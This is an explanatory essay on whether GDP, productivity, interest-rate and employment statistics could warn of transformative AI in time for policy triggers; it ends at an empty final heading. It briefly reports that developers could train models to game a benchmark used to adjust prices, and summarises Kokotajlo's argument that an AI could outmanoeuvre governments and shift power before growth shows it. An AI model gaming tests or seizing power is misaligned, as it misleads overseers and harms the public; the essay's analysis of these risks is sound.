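Economists can estimate AI's value to users by asking how much money people would want for giving it up. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would go without any AI tools for a month in exchange for a hypothetical payment, chosen at random between $1 and $500. From the share who accepted at each price, they estimated an average value of $98 a month in July 2025 and $124.50 in March 2026. Multiplying these values by the number of users and by 12 months gives an annual consumer surplus (the value people receive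 beyond what they pay) of $116 billion in 2025 and $172 billion in 2026.

A small group of users accounts for much of this total. The median user wanted about $11 in March 2026, while 12 percent refused even $500. The researchers capped each user's value at $500, so these 12 percent account for about $60 of the $124.50 average. Nobody knows how much they would want, so the true average could be much higher. It could also be lower, because the offer was hypothetical and some who refused it might accept a real $500.

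These values don't follow capability closely. Collis had already used $98 a month in an estimate for 2024, so the average stayed the same into mid-2025 while models improved. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, which repeats the survey, put the total at $183 billion in July 2026. The increase since March came from new users, and the average value per user fell slightly.

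The total rose by $67 billion in the year to July 2026, or about 0.2 percent of American GDP. Adding this to GDP would be inconsistent because, as Syverson points out, GDP has never included the surplus from other products. For example, it counts bread and medicine at their prices, even when people would have paid far more.

Byrne and colleagues argue that most free digital services belong outside market output. They compare using these services to watching television or playing football with one's children, where people use their own time to produce something for themselves. The comparison fits a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe, but it fits less well for the 49 percent of Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues' respondents who used AI for work, since what they produce with it may already be part of their employer's output.

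GDP also excludes unpaid work at home. A family that does its own tax return adds nothing to GDP, whether or not it uses AI. If AI lets another family stop paying an accountant, GDP falls by the accountant's fee until the accountant finds other work and the family spends the money on something else. Some countries publish separate estimates of household production, but Coyle and Poquiz warn that these usually value unpaid work by the hours people spend on it. A robot that folds the laundry would reduce those hours, and measured household output would fall even though the laundry still gets done.

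### What the 2025 accounting rules change

The System of National Accounts, the international standard for calculating GDP, changed in 2025 for the first time since 2008. Klement, an investment writer, reports that countries will adopt the new version by 2030. According to Strassner's *AI, Data, and the Update of the System of National Accounts*, the new version makes AI a separate item within computer software. It also counts data as an asset that firms produce. The 2008 rules counted databases but not the information in them, as Singh (2025) explains.

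Counting more spending as investment will raise GDP even if nobody produces anything more. A trigger based on GDP growth would therefore need earlier years recalculated under the same rules, or the change in rules could push growth over the threshold. Total factor productivity (TFP) should change less, because the newly counted assets increase measured capital as well as output. Byrne and colleagues found this when they added a wider range of unrecorded investment to the US figures.

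The new rules value the data and AI software that a firm makes for itself at the cost of making them. If AI lets a firm assemble the same dataset for a tenth of the cost, the recorded investment in that dataset falls by 90 percent before any price adjustment. Staff training and reorganisation still don't count as investment, so the J-curve problem remains.

The rules also contain little about AI services. The United Nations' *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation* records a complaint that the draft section on AI did not explain these services. The editors proposed adding "including artificial intelligence computing services" to a paragraph on cloud computing.

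Brookings suggests a more ambitious reform, in which agencies would use benchmark scores to adjust software prices for quality. The result would depend heavily on the choice of benchmark. Measured price declines range from 3.2-fold a year on one test to 24.5-fold on another, which would put the worldwide limit for AI services anywhere from 0.12 to 0.32 points. Developers who trained their models to score well on the chosen test would also raise measured GDP.

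### Which errors hide capability?

Official figures understate AI capability when they leave out extra output that AI lets the economy produce from the same labour and capital. Other measurement errors leave out only welfare, the benefit that people get from AI outside the market.

| Source of error | Effect on official figures | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Quality gains and new products | Output and productivity too low | Capability |
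| Valuing public services at cost | Output and productivity too low | Capability |
| Treating reorganisation as a running cost | Productivity too low at first, then too high | When capability takes effect |
| Wrong prices for AI that firms buy | National total about right, industries wrong | Where capability takes effect |
| Wrong prices for imported chips | GDP about right or too high, TFP too high | How much growth comes from better equipment |
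| Free services | Missing from household consumption | Mostly welfare |
| Unpaid household work | No effect, or lower GDP if AI replaces a paid service | Welfare, and capability when AI replaces paid work |

Better price indexes for the services that AI helps to produce would do the most to make AI capability visible in GDP and productivity figures, because those services are a large part of the economy and errors in measuring their prices could grow as AI spreads. Adding consumer surplus would help much less. Even perfect national accounts would record a laboratory's research with an unreleased model at its cost, regardless of what the model can do.

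## Would growth, interest rates or capital's share give warning in time?

Measurement errors could hide a modest effect of AI on the economy, but not growth several times faster than any large country has sustained. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for early signs of such growth. He describes a singularity as the point at which "rapid growth in information technology and artificial intelligence will cross some boundary" after which improvements build on each other ever faster. In his calculations, the economy reaches that point when annual growth exceeds 20 percent. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

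### Nordhaus's six tests

His argument depends on how easily computers and software, which he calls information capital, can replace other inputs such as labour. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is below one, computing's share of firms' costs falls as computing gets cheaper, and labour holds growth back however good computers become. If it is above one, firms use so much more computing that its share rises. Eventually information capital produces nearly everything, including more information capital, and growth keeps accelerating.

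This reasoning gives economists six signs to look for. The results below are from the January 2017 version of the paper, and each sign is shown with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's later decision on whether to track it.

| Sign | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | Ambiguous | Left out, hard to estimate regularly |
| Faster productivity growth | Negative | Kept |
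| Rising share of income going to capital | Positive, but about 100 years away | Kept |
| Accelerating rise in capital relative to output | Negative | Left out, direction unclear |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Positive, but more than 100 years away | Kept |
| Productivity growth that official accounts miss | Negative | Left out for now, no regular data |

Nordhaus got his dates by extending past trends. In his simulated economy, growth passes 20 percent a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80 percent. The American share was around 40 percent and rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, so it would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years.

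That projection assumes technology will keep improving at its past pace, which a singularity would change. His simulation uses an elasticity of 1.25. With that value, the ratio of capital's share to labour's share grows a fifth as fast as effective capital per worker (the amount of capital multiplied by its productivity). If effective capital per worker grows by 10 percent a year, capital's share takes about 90 years to rise from 40 to 80 percent. At 30 percent a year, it takes about 30 years. The tests can therefore show that a singularity hasn't begun, but the projected dates are reliable only if progress stays steady.

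Nordhaus was still confident that people would have time to prepare, because the shift of income from workers to capital "will flash warning signals".

### Stanford's twelve indicators

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab turned this idea into a regular monitor, the Transformation Tracker. Five of its twelve indicators cover the three signs the lab kept from Nordhaus, and the other seven are additions. Two of those seven use the network-adjusted capital share, which is the share of a purchase that goes to owners of capital across the whole supply chain. Suppose a computer sells for $1,000. Its maker pays $100 to workers, keeps $200 for its owners and pays $700 to suppliers, and half of the suppliers' revenue ultimately goes to owners of capital. Capital then receives $200 plus $350, or 55 percent of the price. A share of 100 percent would mean that machines were making more machines without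 any paid human work.

| Indicator | Why AI-driven growth should raise it | Reading, July 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Labour no longer limits production | Neutral |
| Total factor productivity growth | The same inputs produce more | Neutral |
| Labour productivity growth | Capital does more of the work in each hour | Neutral |
| Ten-year real interest rate | People expect higher incomes, and capital earns more | Mild |
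| Capital's share of income | Income moves from workers to owners | Strong |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Machines make computers with less labour | Neutral |
| Highest network-adjusted capital share in any industry | One industry may automate fully before the rest | Neutral |
| Computing and similar equipment, as a share of business equipment | AI needs chips | Mild |
| Software, as a share of software and research capital | Software becomes more important | Mild |
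| Software and research, as a share of all business capital | Ideas and code replace buildings and other machines | Strong |
| Growth in energy use | More machines use more energy | Neutral |
| Growth in electricity generation | Data centres run on electricity | Mild |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation overall. In its *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), the readings for May were almost unchanged, with seven neutral, three mild and two strong.

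To classify an indicator, the researchers fit a straight-line trend to its history up to 2019, usually from 1997, and measure how far the series tends to stray from the line and for how long. They then simulate thousands of possible paths after 2019, refitting the trend each time to allow for uncertainty about it. The latest one-year average counts as mild evidence of transformation if it is above 80 percent of the simulated values, strong evidence if it is above 95 percent, and evidence against transformation if it is in the bottom 20 percent.

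The researchers centre every simulated path on the trend's 2010 level instead of extending the trend, so an indicator can give a strong reading just by continuing to rise as it did before. Suppose capital's share was 40 percent in 2010, rose by 0.3 percentage points a year and had normally distributed fluctuations with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The cutoff for strong evidence would be about 42.5 percent. The trend alone would pass that in 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release.

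The lab made this choice because it regards a persistent trend as evidence in itself. The choice also prevents an indicator that had been falling from getting a high reading after a small recovery. But the lab describes both series with strong readings as continuing their historical upward trend, and Nordhaus had already found capital's share and information capital rising in data that ended by 2015. The readings show that the economy is moving in the direction the theory predicts, but it was already doing so before generative AI. A trigger would need to test whether these series are rising faster than they used to.

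A trigger rule would also have to allow for chance. If all twelve series were independent and still fluctuated around their 2010 levels, a rule that fired whenever at least one showed strong evidence would give a false alarm 46 percent of the time.

### Building data centres and using AI

BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put US growth at an annual rate of 3.4 percent, up from 2.2 percent in the second quarter. Four weeks later the agency revised the third-quarter figure to 4.3 percent. A trigger set at 4 percent would have fired in November but not in October, even though both estimates covered the same three months.

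Productivity rose much less. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the past two years. That is faster than in 2005–2015 but slower than in 1995–2004, when firms were adopting computers and the internet and productivity grew 2.8 percent a year.

Growth can outpace productivity when a country is building a lot, as the United States is now doing with data centres. Rubinton and Patro (2026) point out in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* that AI already affects GDP through this investment, while economists still debate what it will do to productivity. Economists at the Federal Reserve estimate that AI spending added about 0.73 percentage points to growth, Axios reported in July. The contribution would have been larger if more of the equipment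 had been made in the United States. According to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), net imports of computers and parts alone subtracted 0.45 points, and AI-related products made up 23 percent of American imports in 2025, up from 15 percent in 2023.

This contribution measures how fast spending is rising, not how much AI the country has. If companies spend $500 billion on data centres in each of two years, the second year's spending adds nothing to growth, even though it buys as many new computers as the first. GDP growth could therefore fall while AI became more capable and more widely available. It could also rise because investors were too optimistic. The tracker's mild readings for computing equipment and electricity have the same weakness, since both respond to construction before anyone has done useful work with the new machines.

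*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note from July 17, sorts the public data into three stages that usually occur in order: capability and cost, then investment and adoption, then productivity and jobs. On this view, the third quarter's figures belong mostly to the second stage, investment and adoption.

Of the official figures, labour's share of income comes closest to giving a warning. The International Business Times reported in December that employee pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, which puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Only part of the rest goes to the owners of machines, because it also includes depreciation, some taxes and the income of self-employed people. The decline is also old. Nordhaus found that capital's share had risen by nearly half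 a point a year since 2000, and he noted suspicions that housing and measurement errors explained much of the rise. A slow decline eventually produces a record low, so the record alone is weak evidence about AI.

### Do interest rates show what investors expect?

All these figures describe what has already happened, whereas interest rates also depend on what people expect. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that long-term real rates (rates after inflation) should rise well before AI transforms the economy. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now, and some will want to borrow. People who expect AI to kill everyone have no reason to save either. In both cases fewer people are willing to lend, so borrowers have to offer higher rates.

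The standard equation for this is

*r* = *ρ* + *σg*.

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is expected growth in consumption. *ρ* measures how much people discount the future, including for the chance that they won't be alive to enjoy it, and *σ* measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption to a lean period followed by a rich one. With *ρ* at 1 percent and *σ* at 1, growth of 2 percent gives a real rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives a rate of 31 percent. Real rates never passed 5 percent in the data that Chow and colleagues examined.

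They also checked the equation against history. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next decade or more, although the periods are few and overlap. When they first published the argument, the American 30-year real rate was 1.6 percent. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or investors were badly wrong, in which case anyone who knew better could profit.

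There are reasons to take the second possibility seriously. A trader who bets on explosive growth would collect most of the winnings when money matters much less, and one who bets on extinction would collect most of them when nobody is left to spend them. Either bet pays sooner only if other investors change their minds. Investors also can't react to a model that a company has kept secret. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates.

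Even well-informed investors would send a weak signal until they were fairly sure. Suppose they expect 2 percent growth for the next 20 years, followed by a decade that will bring either 2 percent or 30 percent growth. If *p* is the chance of the faster growth, the same theory (with *σ* at 1) implies that the 30-year real rate rises by

−ln(1 − *p* + *p* × e^(−2.8)) / 30.

The 2.8 is the extra growth, 28 points a year for ten years.

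| Chance of explosive growth | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 points |
| 50% | 2.1 points |
| 90% | 6.2 points |
| 100% | 9.3 points |

The rise is small at first because a bond is worth most to its owner if growth stays slow and money stays scarce. That possibility therefore largely determines the price until investors think it unlikely. A 10 percent chance of extinction within the 30 years would add about the same amount, 0.35 percentage points.

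Ordinary events move rates by more than that. Between March and December 2022, the American 30-year real rate rose from below zero to 1.6 percent while the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation. In this example, rates would rise that much if investors raised their estimate of the chance of explosive growth from zero to about 40 percent. Population ageing, longer retirements and government borrowing also affect rates, so the tracker's mild reading in July could easily have nothing to do with AI.

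A more serious problem is that economists disagree about whether AI would raise or lower interest rates. Nordhaus expected real rates to fall to zero as capital became abundant. Caleb Maresca of New York University has produced models with each result. In his *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), beliefs about AI push rates up long before any breakthrough. In his 2026 model, which Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarises, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. In that model, AI can enrich people who own risky assets, while people who buy safe bonds gain little or lose income and so want to save more.

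Market data so far fit a fall in interest rates better than a rise. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examined American government bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The researchers then split the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their expected date for general AI earlier or later, and found that the fall was concentrated around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier. The fall was larger than would usually occur by chance around other dates in the same years, and no single release accounted for it.

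In the simplest version of the theory behind Chow and colleagues' equation, each release would have lowered investors' expectations of annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or 1.5 points across all 30. Alternatively, investors could have come to think extreme outcomes, such as extinction or an end to scarcity, less likely. Either would be an odd response to good news about AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi consider other explanations, including Maresca's, a rise in saving by people AI makes rich, and greater confidence that the government can repay its debts, but they can't tell from their data which is right.

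Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that long-term yields moved in opposite directions after releases of open-weight and closed models, so the overall effect of AI on rates may be smaller than an estimate based only on closed releases.

Interest rates are otherwise attractive as a trigger. They are available every trading day, statisticians don't revise them, and no AI company could easily manipulate the market for government bonds. But a legislature can't set a threshold without knowing whether danger lies above or below it. Share prices don't solve this problem. Faster growth raises future profits but can also raise the interest rate at which investors discount them, and a greater risk of extinction lowers share prices. Around the same 30 releases, the S&P 500 and the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia mostly moved as they did at other times.

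### Could faster growth come too late?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, argued in a December 2020 post, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, that growth is the wrong thing to watch. He focuses on the "point of no return", after which people who want to reduce the risks from AI have lost most of their ability to do so. That point could come before any economic boom. An AI system that could outmanoeuvre governments, or help a small group do so, might shift power decisively while adding very little to output. Its developer might also use it for research instead of selling it, and other firms would need years to reorganise around anything it did sell. GDP could therefore still be growing at 2 or 3 percent after the point of no return.

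Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, predicted a more gradual change in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds AI that can transform the economy, somebody will build slightly worse AI that is already valuable enough for people to use widely. He therefore expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

A contributor to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of Nordhaus's paper, expects acceleration to come at least 20 to 40 years later than a simple projection of the long-run trend would suggest. The reasoning is statistical. Periods of acceleration tend to follow one another, and the economy has been relatively stagnant for some 40 years. But this pattern rests on few historical episodes, and the earlier ones may have depended on population growth.

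If Christiano is right, a growth trigger could give useful warning. Doubling in four years means growing by 19 percent a year. The threshold would have to be high, because growth can also be fast during a recovery. American GDP grew at an annual rate of about 35 percent in the third quarter of 2020, as businesses reopened, and by about 12 percent over the four quarters to mid-2021. If a government set the threshold at 15 percent over four quarters, and growth jumped from 2 to 19 percent, the four-quarter figure would pass the threshold after a year. The government would learn of it about a month later, with nearly three years of the doubling remaining.

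Events in 2026 partly support both men. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate more than tripled from the start of the year to August, so customers were paying for AI much less capable than the kind Kokotajlo fears, as Christiano predicted. But output per hour grew at an unremarkable pace, so capability can advance a long way before it affects productivity. Neither fact shows how much time would separate a dangerous model from a visible boom.

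For a relief trigger, three years could be enough to expand benefits that a government had already designed. A safety trigger would be late even on Christiano's account, because companies would have to build and sell extremely capable systems before the economy could grow by 19 percent a year.

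## Can employment data show what AI is able to do?

Employment can respond to AI long before national growth speeds up, because employers can leave vacancies unfilled as soon as they think AI could do the work. Payroll records can show the result within two months. But people also lose jobs, or fail to find them, for many other reasons. Researchers usually try to isolate AI's effect by comparing occupations with different levels of exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work people could do, or already do, with AI.

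### Scoring an occupation

The O*NET database lists the tasks in about 800 occupations. In the most widely used ratings, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had people and GPT-4 judge each task. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least double a worker's speed, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise.

In 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic combined these ratings with records of what people do with Claude. Their measure, observed exposure, counts a task only if the raters thought it feasible and enough people use Claude for it at work. The task gets full weight if Claude does all of it and half weight if a person works on it with Claude.

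Medical assistants show how the two methods differ. One of their tasks is authorising drug refills. The raters scored it 1, but Massenkoff and McCrory had not seen Claude do it. The other scores and all the shares of time below are invented.

| Task | Share of time | Theoretical score | Use of Claude | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorise drug refills | 20% | 1 | None | 0 |
| Record patients' histories | 30% | 0.5 | Assistant and Claude together | 0.5 |
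| Schedule appointments | 10% | 1 | Claude alone | 1 |
| Take blood and prepare rooms | 40% | 0 | None | 0 |
| Average, weighted by time | | 0.45 | | 0.25 |

Neither observed exposure nor the theoretical score tracks capability as it grows. If clinics began to automate refills, observed exposure would rise from 25 to 45 percent without any change in the model. If a much better model came out and no clinic used it, observed exposure would stay the same. The theoretical score would also stay the same, because the raters had the models of early 2023 in mind, but researchers could update it by rating the tasks again.

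The gap between the two measures is large. For computing and mathematical occupations, the theoretical score is 94 percent and the observed score is 33 percent. Computer programmers have the highest observed score of any occupation, 75 percent, partly because so many programmers use Claude.

The ratings predict what people use AI for. Tasks with a score of 1 account for 68 percent of Claude's use, and tasks with a score of 0 for only 3 percent. The ratings predict job losses much less reliably. Massenkoff and McCrory point to an earlier attempt to rate which jobs companies could move abroad. It classed about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable, but most of those were still growing healthily a decade later.

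### Evidence from four countries

In the best-known American study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. Their sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They ranked occupations by GPT-4's ratings and divided them into five groups.

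Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent.

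The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. Departures fell in occupations exposed to AI at least as much as elsewhere, whereas mass layoffs would have raised them. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks. In occupations where people mostly collaborate with Claude, employment was flat or rising, especially among experienced workers.

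*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses Danish data that, unlike the ADP data, record whether an employer uses AI. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, such as software development and customer support. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared how these changed for workers who used chatbots and those who didn't. The differences were close to zero, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 2 percent.

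Early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. This is some of the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the decline. However, the records end in December 2024, about a year before coding agents became good enough to do much more work. The comparison would also miss any effect that AI had on both groups of employers. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) reports that an IT services firm told the Federal Reserve it had "paused hiring plans as it considered using AI instead". A study like the Danish one would class that firm as a non-adopter, although AI had already changed its hiring.

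Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale look for signs of AI's effects in the mix of occupations across the American workforce. If AI were automating jobs at scale, the most vulnerable occupations should shrink as a share of employment. They wrote for Brookings that the labour market was broadly stable in the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Their October 14, 2026 analysis again found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

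The French evidence is closer to the ADP results. Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) reports that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at 75,000 contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts also ended, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

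Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, Head Topics reported in November. Hiring of young people in Canada also fell in occupations with little exposure to AI, which suggests a general slowdown. In the ADP data, by contrast, young people's employment in the less exposed occupations grew.

### Why the results differ

The Yale and ADP results can both be right, because the group whose employment fell is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the ADP sample, and about 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. An 11 percent fall in employment among those exposed workers removes at most 0.6 percent of all jobs (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.11), which would hardly change the national mix of occupations.

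The results also depend on whether a study counts hires or employees. Suppose a firm with 100 employees used to hire ten people a year and lose ten, and now hires six and loses six. Its headcount is still 100, but four fewer people get a job there each year. A study of hires would detect that change, but a study of headcount would not. This probably explains the pattern in the French data.

The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms and workers in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, for 2022 to 2024. In the ADP data, young people's employment grew 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. In the government survey, the difference was 2.2 points and could have arisen by chance.

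The two sources are similar on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ most on education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of the difference. Even so, 19 percent is probably too high for the country as a whole, but a large gap in office industries looks real.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

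A real gap could still have a cause other than AI. To test some alternatives, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations that were similar in other respects. The estimates below compare workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth, from November 2022 to June 2026.

| Factors taken into account | Difference in employment growth |
|---|---|
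| None | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Whether people can do the job from home | −17.3 points |
| Share of job adverts that offer remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |
| Interest rates, remote adverts and degrees together | −8.0 points, not statistically significant |

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and higher borrowing costs make employers cautious. But the occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction jobs, tend to be the least exposed to AI, so allowing for rates barely changes the estimate. The measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss technology companies that relied on low rates. Still, rates can't easily explain the timing, because the gap kept widening after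 rates had stabilised and begun to fall.

Technology companies' heavy hiring during the pandemic and later cutbacks probably do not explain the whole gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost the same gap when they excluded computer occupations, and only a slightly smaller one when they excluded technology firms.

The history of the gap also counts against over-hiring as the explanation. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020. That gain had disappeared by November 2022. A simple correction would have stopped there, but relative employment fell by another 17 or 18 points.

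Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation. Junior staff may learn less when their colleagues work from home, which would make them less worth hiring, and many remote jobs are also exposed to AI. Using online professional profiles and job adverts, Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the link between AI and junior hiring weakened considerably once they accounted for remote work.

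*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) also found some relationship between remote work and graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026. However, the ADP gap also appears in occupations that are hard to do from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists. Remote work and AI may also act together. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) suggests that remote jobs are easier to automate.

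Adjusting for education changes the estimate most, cutting it in half. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less prepared for work, which would hurt exposed occupations most because they employ so many graduates. Alternatively, AI may be best at the knowledge people learn from textbooks, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The ADP data can't show which explanation is right. They make interest rates and over-hiring unlikely as the main causes, but AI could still account for anywhere from a small part to most of the gap.

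### How hiring can slow without raising unemployment

HRD America reported that the U.S. unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, which is below every numerical threshold that Senator Schatz and Anthropic have proposed. Hiring stalled that month, and payrolls shrank by 6,000.

The unemployment rate depends on how quickly people enter unemployment as well as how quickly they leave it. If a share *s* of workers become unemployed each month and a share *f* of the unemployed find work, the rate settles where the two flows are equal:

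*u* = *s* / (*s* + *f*).

With invented figures, a fall in hiring by a fifth has these effects:

| Situation | Workers who become unemployed each month | Unemployed people who find work each month | Unemployment rate | Average search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal hiring | 1.2% | 30% | 3.8% | 3.3 months |
| Slower hiring | 1.2% | 24% | 4.8% | 4.2 months |
| Slower hiring and fewer job losses | 0.96% | 24% | 3.8% | 4.2 months |

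In the last case, unemployment is unchanged, but people who lose a job take almost a month longer to find another. Similarly, both hiring and departures have fallen in the ADP data since 2022.

Unemployment figures also leave out young people who stop looking for work, such as a graduate who gives up and returns to university. Anthropic's researchers found that the rate at which young people started jobs in exposed occupations fell by about 14 percent after ChatGPT's release, though the result was barely statistically significant. Unemployment among young workers in those occupations stayed flat. Fairlie and Wu recalculated recent graduates' unemployment rate to include those who said they wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed. The adjusted rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but they still found no significant increase in the summer of 2026.

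Other researchers do find a sign of AI in unemployment data, mostly in how long unemployment lasts. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among the young. People in those occupations took longer to find new jobs, but they weren't losing jobs any faster.

In *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) found the largest slowdown in job finding among people with stable work histories and among those in highly exposed occupations. But their follow-up, *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), shows that less exposed workers account for about half of the national slowdown since mid-2023. They conclude that AI exposure is an important factor but not the dominant one.

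A sudden wave of job losses would be much easier to detect. Massenkoff and McCrory calculate that national unemployment would rise from 4 to 13 percent if every worker in the tenth of the workforce most exposed to AI lost their job. Their method can also detect smaller changes, down to a difference in unemployment of about one percentage point between exposed and unexposed workers.

### Missing jobs and layoffs blamed on AI

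Some analysts compare current employment with its earlier trend. In November 2026, Axios reported an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. This method can detect slow hiring, but the result depends on the assumed trend. If analysts started with 50 million white-collar jobs and projected six years of growth, lowering the assumed annual growth rate by half a percentage point would cut the projection by about 1.5 million jobs, enough to eliminate the shortfall.

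The report also includes observed data, which show that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. That fall is hard to dismiss, but the data don't show what caused it, and the researchers name AI only as a possibility.

Employers announcing layoffs attributed 208,000 job cuts to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count that Fortune reported in December. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with roughly 1.7 million layoffs and dismissals nationwide in an ordinary month. Goldman also estimates that data centre construction employs 319,000 more people than its earlier trend would predict, so building AI may so far have created more jobs than employers say AI has eliminated.

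These announcements can overstate or understate AI's role in job cuts. A chief executive may prefer to tell investors that the company is becoming more efficient rather than admit that sales are weak or that it hired too many people. The French Treasury notes that employers sometimes use AI as a cover for redundancies they are making for other reasons. A company that cuts staff to pay for data centres can truthfully blame AI, even though no AI system has taken over the work of the people it cut. But a company may also hide AI's role to avoid bad publicity or to keep its remaining employees from looking for other jobs.

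Even an honest manager may have no single answer to how many job cuts AI caused. Suppose a call centre employs 100 people. Demand falls by 10 percent, and a chatbot takes over 20 percent of the remaining calls. The company now needs 72 people, so it cuts 28 jobs. If the manager counts the fall in demand first, 10 cuts are attributed to demand and 18 to AI. If the manager counts AI first, 20 are attributed to AI and 8 to demand.

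### New York's question for employers

Since March 2025, New York has asked employers that file a mass-layoff notice whether technological innovation or automation contributed to the job losses. An employer that answers yes must name the technology, such as AI or robots. Companies with at least 50 full-time employees in the state must usually file 90 days before a large layoff, so the answers could give policymakers some warning.

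By early 2026, according to press reports, none of the employers that had filed notices, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had ticked the box to report AI layoffs. Amazon's chief executive had told staff in June 2025 that AI would shrink its corporate workforce over the next few years. The company may still have answered correctly, because an employer can expect AI to replace people later and cut jobs now for another reason. But when no employer ticks the box, policymakers can't tell whether there were no AI layoffs or employers were reluctant to report them. A threshold based on the answers would give employers another reason to leave the box empty.

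The form also covers only layoffs, but most of the evidence points to a fall in hiring. A company that replaces ten departing clerks with software doesn't have to file anything. Federal bills to collect more data could close this gap only if they covered vacancies that employers decide not to fill.

Unemployment claims let researchers study layoffs without relying on employers' explanations. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses claims data from the state's employment department. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite related work by the same team, which found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed occupations. However, claims miss most new graduates, because people generally need a recent work history to qualify for benefits.

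### What a trigger could use

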